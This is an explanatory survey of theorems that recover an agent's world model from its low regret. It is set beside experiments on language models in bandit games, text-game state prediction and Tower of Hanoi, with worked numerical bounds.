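With 100 attempts, a margin of 0.25 and an average regret of 0.05, the two leading terms are 0.173 and 0.075, for a total of about 0.25. With an average regret of 0.2, the total is about 0.47. The remaining terms are at most 0.04, based on the constants in the proof. More attempts shrink the first term but not the second. The table shows the leading terms at a margin of 0.25, and its column for Theorem 1 assumes P = 0.5.

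| Attempts m | Theorem 1, δ at most 0.2 on every goal | Average regret 0.2 | Average regret 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.056 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.018 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| 10,000 | 0.006 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| no limit | 0 | 0.30 | 0.075 |

Deeper goals shrink the effect of failure on the bound toward zero when the limit is on worst-case regret, but not when it is on average regret. Choosing a margin closer to one half lowers the value in the last row, but never below δ̄.

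A better proof couldn't remove this floor. Suppose an agent in a deterministic environment bets perfectly on 95% of the transitions and exactly the wrong way on the other 5%. Its average regret is 0.05. The model recovered from it has an error of 1 on each transition in that 5%, so the average error is also 0.05 at any depth. A worst-case regret bound excludes this agent, because its δ is 1 on some goals. An average bound admits it but doesn't identify which transitions the model gets wrong.

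Slips in execution do more harm here as well. The theorem counts lapses as wrong bets, so the agent that votes correctly but drops out of 1% of attempts has an average regret of at least 0.63 at 100 attempts, which makes the bound useless.

### Why average regret must be far below 1/S

An average can also look good because most of the questions are easy. The probabilities of the S possible next states add up to 1, so their mean is 1/S. In a large environment, nearly all combinations of state, action and next state are therefore impossible or very unlikely, so betting on "rarely" is nearly always right.

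An agent could ignore the question, always bet "at most k" and then carry out the loop perfectly. For a transition with probability P, its bet is wrong when k is below about mP. These cases make up roughly a fraction P of the bets on that transition, and the agent's failure rate is close to 1 on most of them. Its average regret is therefore about P on the transition and about 1/S over all transitions. Nayebi doesn't make this calculation for the fully observed theorem, but it is easy to check. With 20 states and 100 attempts, the agent's average regret is 0.0495 if every action has a single certain outcome, and 0.037 if all 20 next states are always equally likely. The model an observer recovers from this agent has a zero in every cell.

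This example doesn't contradict the theorem, because a model made of zeros has an average error of only 1/S. The theorem's error bound is never below δ̄, so it can guarantee a better model than all zeros only if δ̄ is below 1/S, and in practice well below, since the other terms add to the bound. With 20 states, that means an average regret well under 0.05. With a thousand states, it means well under 0.001, which is too small a shortfall for a test of a few hundred tasks to detect. The 20-state experiment used a mean regret of 0.04 to mark competence, which is close to 1/20, though the comparison isn't exact because the experiment used different bets and a different way of averaging.

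Nayebi's theorems for partly observed environments require an evaluation in which each side of the bet is clearly right some of the time. Nayebi explains that a constant policy could otherwise have very low regret without any knowledge. The theorem for fully observed environments has no such condition, and its uniform average over all next states comes close to violating it when S is large.

An experimenter could fix this by choosing the bets so that half concern outcomes the action has just produced and half concern outcomes it has not. In an environment without chance, an agent that always said "rarely" would then have an average regret of about 0.5, as would one that always said "often". The theorem as stated would not cover this mixture, because it averages over all combinations equally, but the step from regret to wrong bets would still hold.

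### Bets against a lottery

When the agent sees only part of the environment, Nayebi asks what the agent can predict instead of trying to recover the transition probabilities. A *test* is a fixed series of actions and a set of results that count as success, for instance "run these three commands, and the last one reports no errors". After any history, the test succeeds with some probability p. The agent bets on whether the test will succeed, and the actions then run as prescribed.

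Low average regret on yes-or-no bets of this kind means that the agent usually picks the right side when the odds are lopsided. If the average regret is 0.05 and half of the bets have a margin of at least 0.25, the agent picks the wrong side of those bets no more than 15% of the time. But you can't tell from its answers how likely the event is. Nayebi constructs two environments in which a hidden coin is weighted towards the same side but by different amounts. An optimal agent gives the same answers in both, so no observer can distinguish the two weights.

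To solve this, the experimenter has the agent choose between a prize if the test succeeds and a prize if an independent lottery with a known chance λ pays out. The experimenter repeats the question for K lotteries with evenly spaced chances and estimates p as the share of lotteries that the agent turns down. The mean squared error of the estimates is at most 2δ̄ + 1/(4K²), where δ̄ is now the average regret over tests, histories and lotteries. With ten lotteries and an average regret of 0.05, the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) is at most 0.32. Always answering 0.5 would give a slightly smaller error than that if the true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1. Lowering this bound to 0.1 requires an average regret below 0.004 with ten lotteries, and below 0.005 however many lotteries are used.

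Low average regret is also weak evidence that an agent models rare events. An agent that always takes the lottery has an average regret of about p/2 on an event with probability p, so it can ignore an event that happens 1% of the time and still have an average regret of only about 0.005.

Even so, the lottery bets are the easiest result in this group to apply to a language-model agent. The agent doesn't have to return to the same state, the environment doesn't have to be communicating, and the depth is only the length of the test. Nayebi suggests the bets for frontier agents in open-ended settings. The evaluator still needs the true p to calculate regret, which in practice means restarting the agent's environment from the same point many times. There is also less to prove than in Theorem 1, because low regret on bets about what will happen is close to what most people mean by good prediction.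 The theorem mainly converts one measure of prediction into another, and it doesn't show that an agent that fixes bugs well would also bet well.

### A regret bound that the agent sometimes breaks

*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) makes an assumption between bounding regret on every goal and bounding it on average. The agent must satisfy a regret bound on most goals but may break it on a few. The conclusion covers only part of the environment. It builds on the idea of an *affordance*, a pair of a state and an action in which the action does what the agent intends. For example, "pick up the block" is afforded when a robot hand is next to the block, but not when the hand is across the room and can't reach it.

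Regret ζ here is the best achievable chance of success, using the same afforded actions, minus the agent's own chance. On diagnostic goals, where the best chance is at least one half, a regret of ζ corresponds to a failure rate δ between ζ and 2ζ. On ordinary tasks the two measures can differ much more. If the best possible agent succeeds 5% of the time and the actual agent never does, ζ is 0.05 and δ is 1.

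Let β be the chance that the agent exceeds the bound ζ on a randomly drawn task of the required depth (the paper uses δ for this quantity). The theorem assumes a deterministic agent, a communicating environment, a state with at least two afforded actions, and β below one half. It also assumes that breaking the bound on one task is independent of how the agent does on any other. The agent's policy then encodes a partial model P̂ such that, for every afforded pair and every ε above zero,

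Pr( |P̂ − P| ≥ φ + ε ) ≤ ρ^(mε) / (1−ρ), where φ = ½ √( (1+ζ) / (m(1−ζ)) ) and ρ = 2√( β(1−β) )

The term φ is the error that remains even if the agent never breaks the bound. The right-hand side bounds the chance that occasional lapses push the error further out. With 50 attempts, ζ = 0.2 and β = 0.1, φ is 0.087 and ρ is 0.6, so the chance of an error of 0.29 or more is at most 1.5%. For an error of 0.19 or more, the limit rises to 19%, and for small ε it exceeds 100% and gives no information. The guarantee weakens quickly as lapses become more common. With β = 0.3, getting the same 1.5% limit at ε = 0.2 takes about 380 attempts.

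The proof orders the agent's answers by k. Without lapses, the answers would switch once. Lapses flip some of them, and the observer picks the switch point that disagrees with the fewest answers. For this point to be far from the true one, lapses must flip at least half the answers in a long stretch, which is exponentially unlikely because the lapses are independent.

The theorem depends mostly on independence, which is the assumption least likely to hold. An agent that believes P is 0.9 when it is 0.5 gets nearly every bet wrong for k between 0.5m and 0.9m, because all those answers come from the same belief. Every wrong bet in the 20-state experiment came from a mistaken belief of this kind. Such errors cluster on the transitions the agent misunderstands, so an agent could keep β at 0.1 overall and still have some transitions badly wrong. Khetarpal and colleagues describe their premise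 as a bound that holds on average over the tasks, but without independence an average bound doesn't guarantee accuracy on any particular transition, as the agent with 5% of its transitions backwards showed. The theorem fits an agent that fails by accident, such as by slipping while executing a correct plan, but not one that fails from ignorance.

The restriction to afforded actions suits language models better. A coding agent may know well what a dozen common commands do and nothing about the hundreds of others on the same machine, so we should expect it to have a partial model.

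In another experiment in the paper, a language model predicted the results of a simulated robot's moves during a search for a plan. With three blocks, a search that used the model's predictions for every action found no reward within its budget of four simulated attempts. A search limited to actions the language model had listed as possible needed an average of 2.75 attempts over four runs. Searches using programmed, error-free lists did a little better. This is evidence that considering only sensible actions helps a planner. It doesn't test the theorem, because nobody measured the language model's regret on deep goals or extracted a model from its choices.

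### What the agent has to remember

In a partly observed environment, the last observation may not be enough to act well, and two of the 2026 papers turn this into a requirement on memory. Nayebi considers pairs of histories that end in the same observation but call for opposite bets. If an agent's memory merges the two histories, it answers both alike, so it must be wrong about one of them. At a margin of 0.25, average regret is at least one third in each merged case, so if 30% of the sampled cases are merged, the agent's average regret is at least 0.1. This could happen in a language-model agent whose harness replaces old messages with a summary. If two sessions end with the same screen but only one has changed the database, and the summaries omit that difference, the agent can't act correctly in both.

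Yamin, Deka and colleagues, in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, prove a similar result for agents that maximise a discounted reward, which counts later rewards for less. Their agent faces one of several environments without being told which. Suppose that good policies in two of the environments pass through the same state with probability at least ρ, and that the right actions there differ, with every right action better than every wrong one by at least a fixed gap. If the agent comes within ε of the best achievable reward in both environments, its memory at that state must differ between them. The difference is measured by total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. It is at least 1 minus two terms of the form ε/(ρ × γᵗ × gap), where γ is here the discount factor and t is the time at which the agent reaches the state.

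If ρ = 0.9, the gap is 1, ε is 0.1, γ is 0.99 and the agent reaches the state at step 20 in both environments, the distance is at least 0.73. The bound falls with time because a late mistake reduces discounted reward only slightly. With these numbers, it reaches zero at about 150 steps. The bound is therefore weakest for the long tasks where memory seems most important.

Yamin and colleagues point out that distinguishing two environments falls far short of modelling either of them. Their second theorem does reach a model of local transitions, but it assumes that the agent's memory already suffices to predict the values of a set of one-step probe goals. No success rate establishes this assumption, because it concerns what the memory contains.

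### Many environments instead of many goals

All of these theorems except the one about unlabelled environments keep the environment fixed. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) keeps the goal fixed and changes the environment. It describes the environment as a causal network, in which arrows run from causes to effects and each variable has probabilities that depend on its causes. An outsider can intervene on a variable by fixing it to a value or shifting it, regardless of the other variables, and can mix interventions by applying each with some probability. The agent knows which intervention has occurred and must choose well without retraining.

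If the agent is optimal under every such mixture, an observer can reconstruct the whole network of variables that affect the agent's reward, including its arrows and probabilities. This holds for almost all environments, apart from finely tuned exceptions. If the agent falls short of the optimum by at most a fixed amount of expected reward, the observer can reconstruct an approximate network, which may omit weak causal links. For small shortfalls, the error grows in proportion to the shortfall. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to act with low regret under these interventions.

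The proof again depends on finding the point at which the agent switches decisions. In a simplified example, a doctor must decide whether to treat patients who have a disease with unknown probability p, and scores 1 when the decision matches the patient's condition. An intervention makes a share λ of all patients ill. A perfect doctor starts treating everyone when half of the patients are ill. If that happens at λ = 0.375, p must be 0.2. A doctor whose average score may be up to 0.1 below the best possible can switch anywhere between about 0.31 and 0.44, so the observer's estimate of p can fall anywhere between 0.11 and 0.27.

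The premise is demanding because the agent must cope with interventions on every variable in the environment. It also covers only single decisions that don't change the environment, such as a diagnosis or a prediction, which excludes most of what an agent does when it uses a computer. Richens and Everitt expected that this restriction could be removed, and according to Yamin and colleagues, Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result to sequences of decisions in 2025.

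"Causal" has a limited meaning in both lines of work. Nayebi shows that even a perfect score on the diagnostic goals does not determine what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent had acted differently. Suppose two actions each lead to state 1 half the time. In one world, a hidden coin fixes the outcome whichever action the agent takes. In the other, the second action reverses the coin's result. The transition probabilities are the same in both worlds, so an agent can give the same answers in both and be optimal in each.

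An observer learns far less when neither goals nor environments vary. In the LessWrong result, the optimal policy for a single reward function gave only about 46 bits in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. In the same environment, diagnostic goals with 50 attempts could give up to about 11,000 bits, because each of the 2,000 transitions has 51 possible switch points. This evidence suggests that how close a language model comes to perfection at one kind of task matters less than how many different tasks it does nearly optimally in the same environment, or how many altered versions of that environment it can still do them in. Nayebi lists a 2026 paper by Harwood, Faustino and Altair on optimal reward maximisers among the recent work on fully observed environments.

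### Requirements by theorem

The examples in the table use P = 0.5 wherever the bound depends on P.

| Result | Agent and environment | Competence required | What an observer learns | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richens and colleagues, Theorem 1 | Deterministic agent, full view | δ below 1 on every goal to depth 2m + 1 | Every transition probability | Error 0.08 at δ = 0.2, m = 50 |
| Cifuentes, random choices | Any agent, full or partial view, goals about true states, no deadline | δ below 0.5 on every goal to depth 2m + 1 | Every transition probability | Error 0.13 at δ = 0.2 and 0.21 at δ = 0.45, m = 50 |
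| Cifuentes, two alternatives | Deterministic agent, full view | δ below 0.5 on every two-alternative goal to depth 6m + 1 | Every transition probability | Error shrinks as log m / m |
| Nayebi, average regret | Any agent, full view | Mean δ over all diagnostic goals, well below 1/S to be informative | Transition probabilities on average, not individually | Error 0.25 at mean δ = 0.05, m = 100 |
| Nayebi, lottery bets | Any agent, partial view | Mean δ over tests, histories and lotteries | Probabilities of the tested events | Typical error 0.1 needs mean δ below 0.005 |
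| Khetarpal and colleagues | Deterministic agent, full view | Regret at most ζ except with chance β below 0.5, lapses independent | Transition probabilities of afforded actions | Error of 0.29 or more has chance at most 1.5% at ζ = 0.2, β = 0.1, m = 50 |
| Richens and Everitt | One decision that leaves the environment unchanged | Small loss of reward under every mixture of interventions | Approximate causal network | Doctor with loss 0.1: p between 0.11 and 0.27 when the truth is 0.2 |
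| Yamin and colleagues, memory | Agent not told which environment it is in | Reward within ε of the best in every environment and for every goal | That memory separates the environments | Distance at least 0.73 at ε = 0.1, step 20 |

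## Small decision problems where the best possible result is known

For most real tasks, nobody knows how well the best possible agent would do, but for a game with a few buttons, a short calculation gives the answer. Researchers have given such games to language models for several years, mostly to test whether the models explore sensibly, so the results need some conversion before they can be compared with the theorems' assumptions.

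### Early bandit experiments

In a multi-armed bandit, a player repeatedly chooses among several options, each with its own fixed chance of giving a reward. The player doesn't know these chances and sees only the result of the option it just chose, so it has to try options that may be bad to find the best one.

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on a game in which one option paid out 60% of the time and the other four each paid out 40% of the time. The prompt described the game and the results so far, and the models had no special training for it. Five two-way choices about the wording gave 32 prompt designs. With the plainest prompt, in more than 60% of its 500-round runs, GPT-4 chose the best option only a handful of times and then never again.

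The only combination that reliably kept exploring was GPT-4 with a prompt that hinted it should explore, asked for step-by-step reasoning, and gave the average payoff for each option instead of the raw history. The same prompt without the averages failed. In the theorem's terms, the successful agent was GPT-4 plus the harness that computed the averages.

*Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, also from 2024, removed the need to explore by telling the agents after each round how every option would have done. For a large share of the payoff sequences tested, the agents' total regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds, so their average regret per round shrank. Together, the two studies suggest that the models of that time had more trouble gathering evidence than using it.

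### Why bandit regret is not δ

*DORA Explorer* (2026), which proposes a way to make language models explore more, defines cumulative regret in the usual way, as the number of rounds times the best option's average payoff, minus the expected payoff of the options the player chose. In the five-option game, a player who chooses at random loses an average of 0.16 per round, or 16 of a possible 60 points over 100 rounds. Such a player collects 73% of the best possible payoff without learning anything.

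The failure rate δ compares chances of achieving a goal, so the missing 27% is not a value of δ. A player stuck on one of the 40% options for all 100 rounds has a cumulative regret of 20. If the goal is to win at least 30 rounds, this player nearly always succeeds and δ is about 0.015. If the goal is to win at least 60, the best player succeeds 54% of the time and the stuck player less than once in 10,000 attempts, so δ is above 0.999.

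Bandit regret also reveals less about what the player knows. If winning and losing count as two states, the payoff chances are transition probabilities. A player with zero regret always takes the 60% option, and would do the same if the other options paid out 10% of the time instead of 40%. From these choices, an observer can learn which option is best but not how large any of the probabilities are, as with the one-step agents in Theorem 2.

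### Newer models and misleading names

*Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) used three options with average payoffs of 75, 50 and 25. It scaled regret so that always choosing the best option scores 0 and always choosing the worst scores 1, which puts random choice at 0.5. The figures below come from games without noise, where trying each option once reveals the best one.

| Player | Random strings as names, bandit game | Misleading rank names, bandit game | Misleading rank names, clothing game |
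|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.29 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| UCB1, a standard bandit algorithm | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The misleading names called the worst option "Highest" and the best one "Lowest". With these names, OLMo chose the worst option almost every time in the clothing game. When the same names were accurate, its regret was between 0.00 and 0.04. The transition probabilities were identical in both cases, so a language model's failure rate depends on an environment's wording as well as its transition probabilities. Low regret in a well-labelled environment may show only that the model can read the labels. These were small models with ten runs per condition. The Gemini model resisted most of the misleading labels, but in the clothing game, names that drew on general knowledge raised its regret to 0.56.

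### A game with an exact optimum

Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, designed a game that ends in either success or failure, which makes δ easier to calculate. One of four buttons shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player tries buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some blocked at random, and then names the biased one. The best possible strategy succeeds in 67.8% of games. Humans succeeded in about 61%, roughly the same as the best language models, such as GPT-5 mini.

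A success rate of 61% corresponds to an average δ of about 0.10, and random guessing corresponds to 0.63. These values are relative to an optimum of 67.8%, the success rate of the best player who has to discover the biased button. Theorem 1, however, assumes that the agent sees the full state. A player who could see which button was biased would never fail, and relative to that player, a 61% success rate corresponds to a δ of 0.39.

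Guiomar and colleagues also split each player's loss into the part due to choosing evidence poorly and the part due to misreading it. They calculated how often a perfect reasoner would have succeeded with the evidence the player had gathered, and compared that rate with the optimum and with the player's actual result. Across eight models, extended reasoning reduced the loss from misreading by 10.9 percentage points and the loss from poor choice by only 3.0. Several models read the evidence as well as people did, but every model was worse than people at gathering it, which fits the pattern of 2024.

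Although the game may last 15 rounds, it is shallow in the theorems' sense because its goal has only one sub-goal, which is to name the right button at the end.

### Decisions at a threshold

*Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the experiment closest to the theorem's bets. The model received a table of past cases with yes-or-no features and known outcomes, then a description of a new case. It stated the probability of a positive outcome. In separate prompts, it made nine decisions about the same case, each with different penalties for the two possible mistakes. The best decision therefore changed at a different probability each time, much as the best branch of a diagnostic goal changes with k.

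Sun and colleagues generated the tables themselves, so they knew the right probability and could separate the regret caused by a wrong stated probability from the regret caused by a decision that didn't fit the stated probability. When the cases had no features or only one, GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning effort had zero regret at every threshold, as did Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with high effort. With three and five features, regret appeared and grew, mainly because the stated probabilities were wrong. GPT-5.5 without reasoning had high regret even on the simplest tables, because its decisions didn't fit its own estimates. When the prompt supplied the probability, it still chose the matching action only 87% to 90% of the time, while the version with medium effort did so reliably.

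Models with reasoning switched on can therefore bet consistently on a probability they can read off a table. This removes one worry about using the extraction procedure on language models, namely that their answers might be inconsistent. But the table was in the prompt, so the test gives little evidence of what a model has learned about an environment by acting in it.

Sun and colleagues' regret also penalises errors much less than δ does. Suppose the true probability is 0.7 and a model acts as if it were below 0.6. In a standard threshold decision, this adds 0.1 to the expected loss. The worst possible mistake would add 0.6, so the normalised regret is 0.17. In the earlier worked example, the bet on "at most 12" of 21 attempts raised δ to at least 0.83, because repetition turns a modest difference in odds into a near-certainty.

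### What a test with diagnostic goals would look like

No study that turned up in searches to October 2026 had given the theorem's diagnostic goals to a language model. Khetarpal and colleagues had one predict a robot's moves for a planner, and Lu and colleagues used bets on counts, but only with grid-world agents. A prompt for such a test could read as follows, for an agent that has already spent some time in a simple factory game:

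> You are in the control room. You can press the button marked "qv7" or the button marked "t2k".
>
> Complete either one of these two tasks.
>
> Task 1: Press qv7 now. After that, come back to the control room and press qv7, 21 times in all. The valve must open on at most 14 of those 21 presses.
>
> Task 2: Press t2k now. After that, come back to the control room and press qv7, 21 times in all. The valve must open on more than 14 of those 21 presses.
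>
> The press you make now does not count towards the 21. There is no time limit. Which button do you press first?

If the valve opens 70% of the time, Task 2 has a 55% chance of success and t2k is the right answer. If the count is 15 instead of 14, qv7 is right. The experimenter would ask the question for every count from 0 to 20, each time in a fresh context, and look for the point where the answers change. The buttons need meaningless names because of the results with misleading labels, and the experimenter should also swap the names and the order of the tasks. With 20 repeats per count, testing one transition takes 420 answers, or about 100 if the experimenter searches for the switch point by halving.

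Two control questions would help to explain a wrong answer. One would supply the valve's true probability, as Sun and colleagues did, to distinguish not knowing the probability from miscalculating with it. The other would ask for the probability directly. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) has a template for this second question. The paper asks it five times per case, in a separate context without any actions or payoffs, and averages the answers.

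The same work shows how to use monetary choices instead of counting. Its prompts offer a choice between a certain cost of 100 and an uncertain amount equal to 100 divided by the chosen threshold. For a threshold of 0.7, the model could pay 100 now or risk losing 143 if the valve opens, so it should pay only if it thinks the valve has more than a 70% chance of opening. This test needs no loops, but it measures only what the agent would bet, not whether it can get back to the control room 21 times. To measure δ, the experimenter would have to let the agent carry out the task it chose.

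Lu and colleagues use a different bet, between exactly r successes and exactly r + 1. For 50 attempts, P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, their bound on the error is 0.044, compared with 0.075 under Theorem 1. But even the best agent rarely wins this bet. Exactly 25 successes in 50 attempts happens only 11% of the time, so measuring δ by running the agent would take many more runs.

### Predicting the next state in text games

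In a game without chance, one attempt is enough, and the diagnostic bet becomes a question of whether a given action leads to a given result. *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, December 2025) measured something similar. It gave language models the history of an episode and the next action, then checked whether the predicted reply exactly matched the environment's, including whether the task was complete.

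Li and colleagues used five text environments: household chores (ALFWorld), science experiments (SciWorld), text adventures (TextWorld), an online shop (WebShop) and calls to software tools (StableToolBench). The table shows the share of exact matches for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of the prompted models in most environments, and for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that they trained on recorded episodes.

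| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B after training | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 65% | 77% | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld | 57% | 73% | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld | 18% | 49% | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 59% | 57% | 79.1% | 0.67 |
| StableToolBench | 0% | 0% | 48.9% | not measured |

The consistency ratio covers whole episodes rather than a fixed number of steps. Agents such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted tasks inside the trained Qwen model, which simulated the environment. Li and colleagues then replayed the same actions in the real environment and divided the success rate by the agents' success rate when acting there directly. A ratio near 1 means that plans made in the simulation succeed in the real environment about as often as plans made there.

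Exact matching is a strict test. If every mismatch in TextWorld ruined the episode, an accuracy of 70.6% would leave only 3% of ten-step episodes intact. The ratio is 0.92, so many mismatches must be differences in wording. The ratio is worst in WebShop, where the model has to invent search results. When Li and colleagues started the simulation from real search results, GPT-4o's ratio there rose from 0.56 to nearly 1.

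Better prediction also helped the agents, though not by much in most cases. A purchase in WebShop ends the episode and can't be undone, so the shop breaks the theorem's condition that every state be reachable from every other. Li and colleagues let agents simulate a purchase first and go ahead only if the simulation predicted success. With up to four such checks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 61% to 65% and GPT-5 from 51% to 54%. GPT-4-turbo gained most, from 18% to 33% with up to two checks, but fell back to 26% with up to 50. In two environments, small agents also succeeded more often if they learned to predict the environment before learning to act in it.

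These results show that a language model can learn a very accurate model of a text game from tens of thousands of recorded episodes. The predictor and the agents in the main tests were different networks, so the results don't show that competence at the game produces such a model.

### Reading the theorem backwards

If competence requires an accurate model, an agent without one can't be competent. An experimenter who knows the true probabilities can therefore refute a claimed failure rate from a few of the agent's bets, without having it carry out any loop. In the factory game, even an agent that bets on "at most 12" in only 30% of repeats has a δ of about 0.25 or more on that goal, whatever it does next.

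A bad bet violates the regret bound, but Lu and colleagues say they can't tell whether poor behaviour on a transition comes from a planning error or a wrong model. They also prove that if an agent fails a set of goals, someone can construct a false environment in which the same behaviour would count as competent. Choices alone can't show that an agent's model is accurate, so an auditor has to compare them with the true probabilities or with good estimates.

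A wrong answer to a direct question is much weaker evidence. The question "what will happen if you press this?" isn't one of the theorem's goals, and an agent can answer it badly while acting well. *From Word to World* contains a striking case, because Li and colleagues tested some of the same models as predictors and as agents:

| Environment | GPT-5, next state predicted | GPT-5, tasks solved | GPT-4o-mini, next state predicted | GPT-4o-mini, tasks solved |
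|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 35% | 91% | 45% | 8% |
| SciWorld | 13% | 68% | 41% | 13% |
| TextWorld | 9% | 100% | 0.4% | 97% |
| WebShop | 46% | 51% | 57% | 6% |

GPT-4o-mini predicted household states better than GPT-5 when neither was given examples, but it solved only a twelfth as many household tasks. Format explains part of GPT-5's low prediction accuracy, since three examples raised it from 35% to 67% in ALFWorld. It would therefore have been wrong to infer from the 35% that GPT-5 didn't know how drawers and cupboards work.

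Medical decisions show a similar gap. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) asked models for the probability of a diagnosis and, in a separate context, for a decision about the same patient. The decisions helped predict the true diagnosis even after accounting for the stated probabilities, so they contained information that the probabilities left out. Training can widen this gap. When Sun and colleagues rewarded a model only for good decisions, its decisions improved but its stated probabilities did not.

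The gap seems to be small for strong models. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), Yamin, Tang and colleagues found only slight discrepancies in the best models. A single stated probability from these models recovered over 90% of the predictive performance obtained by combining many of their responses. Weak models' stated probabilities were much poorer summaries of their responses. For a strong model, then, asking directly for a probability is a reasonable and quick first test, though a wrong answer doesn't settle the matter.

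Comparing an agent's result with the best possible one has limits too, because an agent may have an accurate model and still act badly. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to help reconstruct the rules of small grid worlds from recorded episodes, then plans with those rules. In a world of four rooms, 40 of 49 exactly correct reconstructions earned an average reward of 0.049, when the best possible was 0.639. The planner did poorly because it had a limited budget and had to keep track of a position it couldn't fully see.

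## Long puzzles whose steps can be counted

Bandits and button games have known optimal results, but their goals consist of very few sub-goals. Tower of Hanoi also has a known optimum, and a tester can make it as long as they like by adding disks, without changing the rules. The player starts with a stack of disks on the first of three pegs, the largest at the bottom, and must rebuild it on the third peg, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks, the shortest solution takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight, 1,023 for ten and 1,048,575 for twenty. A perfect player always succeeds, so δ is one minus the success rate.

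### The puzzle as an environment

The Tower of Hanoi with D disks has 3ᴰ possible positions. The rules never change, the whole position is visible, and a player can get from any position to any other, so the puzzle satisfies Theorem 1's assumptions about the environment, provided that an illegal move leaves the disks where they are. In the tests described below, the first illegal move instead fails the whole attempt, which in effect adds a state the player cannot leave unless allowed to start again.

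The depth of a goal depends on how the tester states it. "Move the stack to the third peg" is a single "eventually" sub-goal, so its depth is 1 however many moves it takes. If the goal prescribes every move, each move is a sub-goal and the depth equals the number of moves. This is the case only in tests that give the agent a strategy and check every move against it.

### Collapse at around eight disks

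In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, reasoning models that write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Each model had to list all its moves in one answer. A simulator checked the moves one by one and accepted any legal route to the final position. The researchers analysed 25 answers per model for each puzzle size, with a limit of 64,000 tokens for Claude and DeepSeek.

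Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time. The reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and their accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond that. With eight disks, the first wrong move was typically around move 40 or 50 of 255. With ten disks, it was within about the first 100 of 1,023 moves. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt made almost no difference.

A small, steady error rate would produce much of this drop. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles, which implies a success rate of 99.3% per move if its errors were independent. At that rate, it would solve 43% of puzzles with seven disks, 3% with nine and 0.1% with ten. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so a success rate that falls smoothly with the number of moves appears to drop suddenly when plotted against the number of disks.

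Claude's first error came before move 50 in some twelve-disk puzzles but after move 100 in some ten-disk puzzles. A fixed error rate per move doesn't fully explain this, since it would put the first error at about the same place in both. A model may therefore be less reliable per move when it attempts a longer solution in one go.

Shojaee and colleagues also ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, which removes the randomness from its answers, and it failed at eight disks. They conclude that random sampling is not the main cause of the collapse. In the theorem's terms, R1's δ on the eight-disk puzzle was about 0.82 with sampling. Without sampling it was 1, because a deterministic agent's δ here can only be 0 or 1.

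The test format also differs from Theorem 1, whose agent observes the full state at every step. A model that writes all 255 moves in one answer is not shown the disks' positions after each move and has to track them itself.

### Output limits and impossible crossings

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply drafted largely by the language model Claude Opus, objected that the models were hitting limits on answer length. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room to solve puzzles of up to 12 or 13 disks. Lawsen conceded that the collapse came at fewer than nine disks, and attributed it to models cutting long answers short. One model stopped with the words "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with more than twelve disks, but answered that the first wrong move comes far too early for a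 length limit to explain it.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested the objection by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, with each prompt starting from the position the last one had reached. Shorter answers did not remove the problem. In ten trials per size, the model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies taking turns did worse, struggling from four disks on and often moving disks back and forth indefinitely without making an illegal move.

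Lawsen also asked four models, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. Accuracy was very high, but there were few trials. Shojaee and colleagues reply that letting models use tools would show nothing about their own ability to carry out a long chain of steps. In terms of Theorem 1, the two sides disagree about which agent to measure, because a model that runs a program and a model that writes out every move are different agents, and their δ can differ enormously.

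*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) found the same contrast on problems built from circuits, which the tester can make deeper. Without tools, two frontier models collapsed at high depth, even though every request ran to completion. With code execution, their success rate per step stayed much more stable.

Lawsen's other objection concerned River Crossing, in which pairs of actors and agents must cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is present. The boat in the larger puzzles held three people, which makes the puzzle unsolvable for six or more pairs. Shojaee and colleagues had scored the models' failures on these unsolvable puzzles as errors. The highest achievable success rate on such a puzzle is zero, so every agent meets the theorem's regret bound on that goal.

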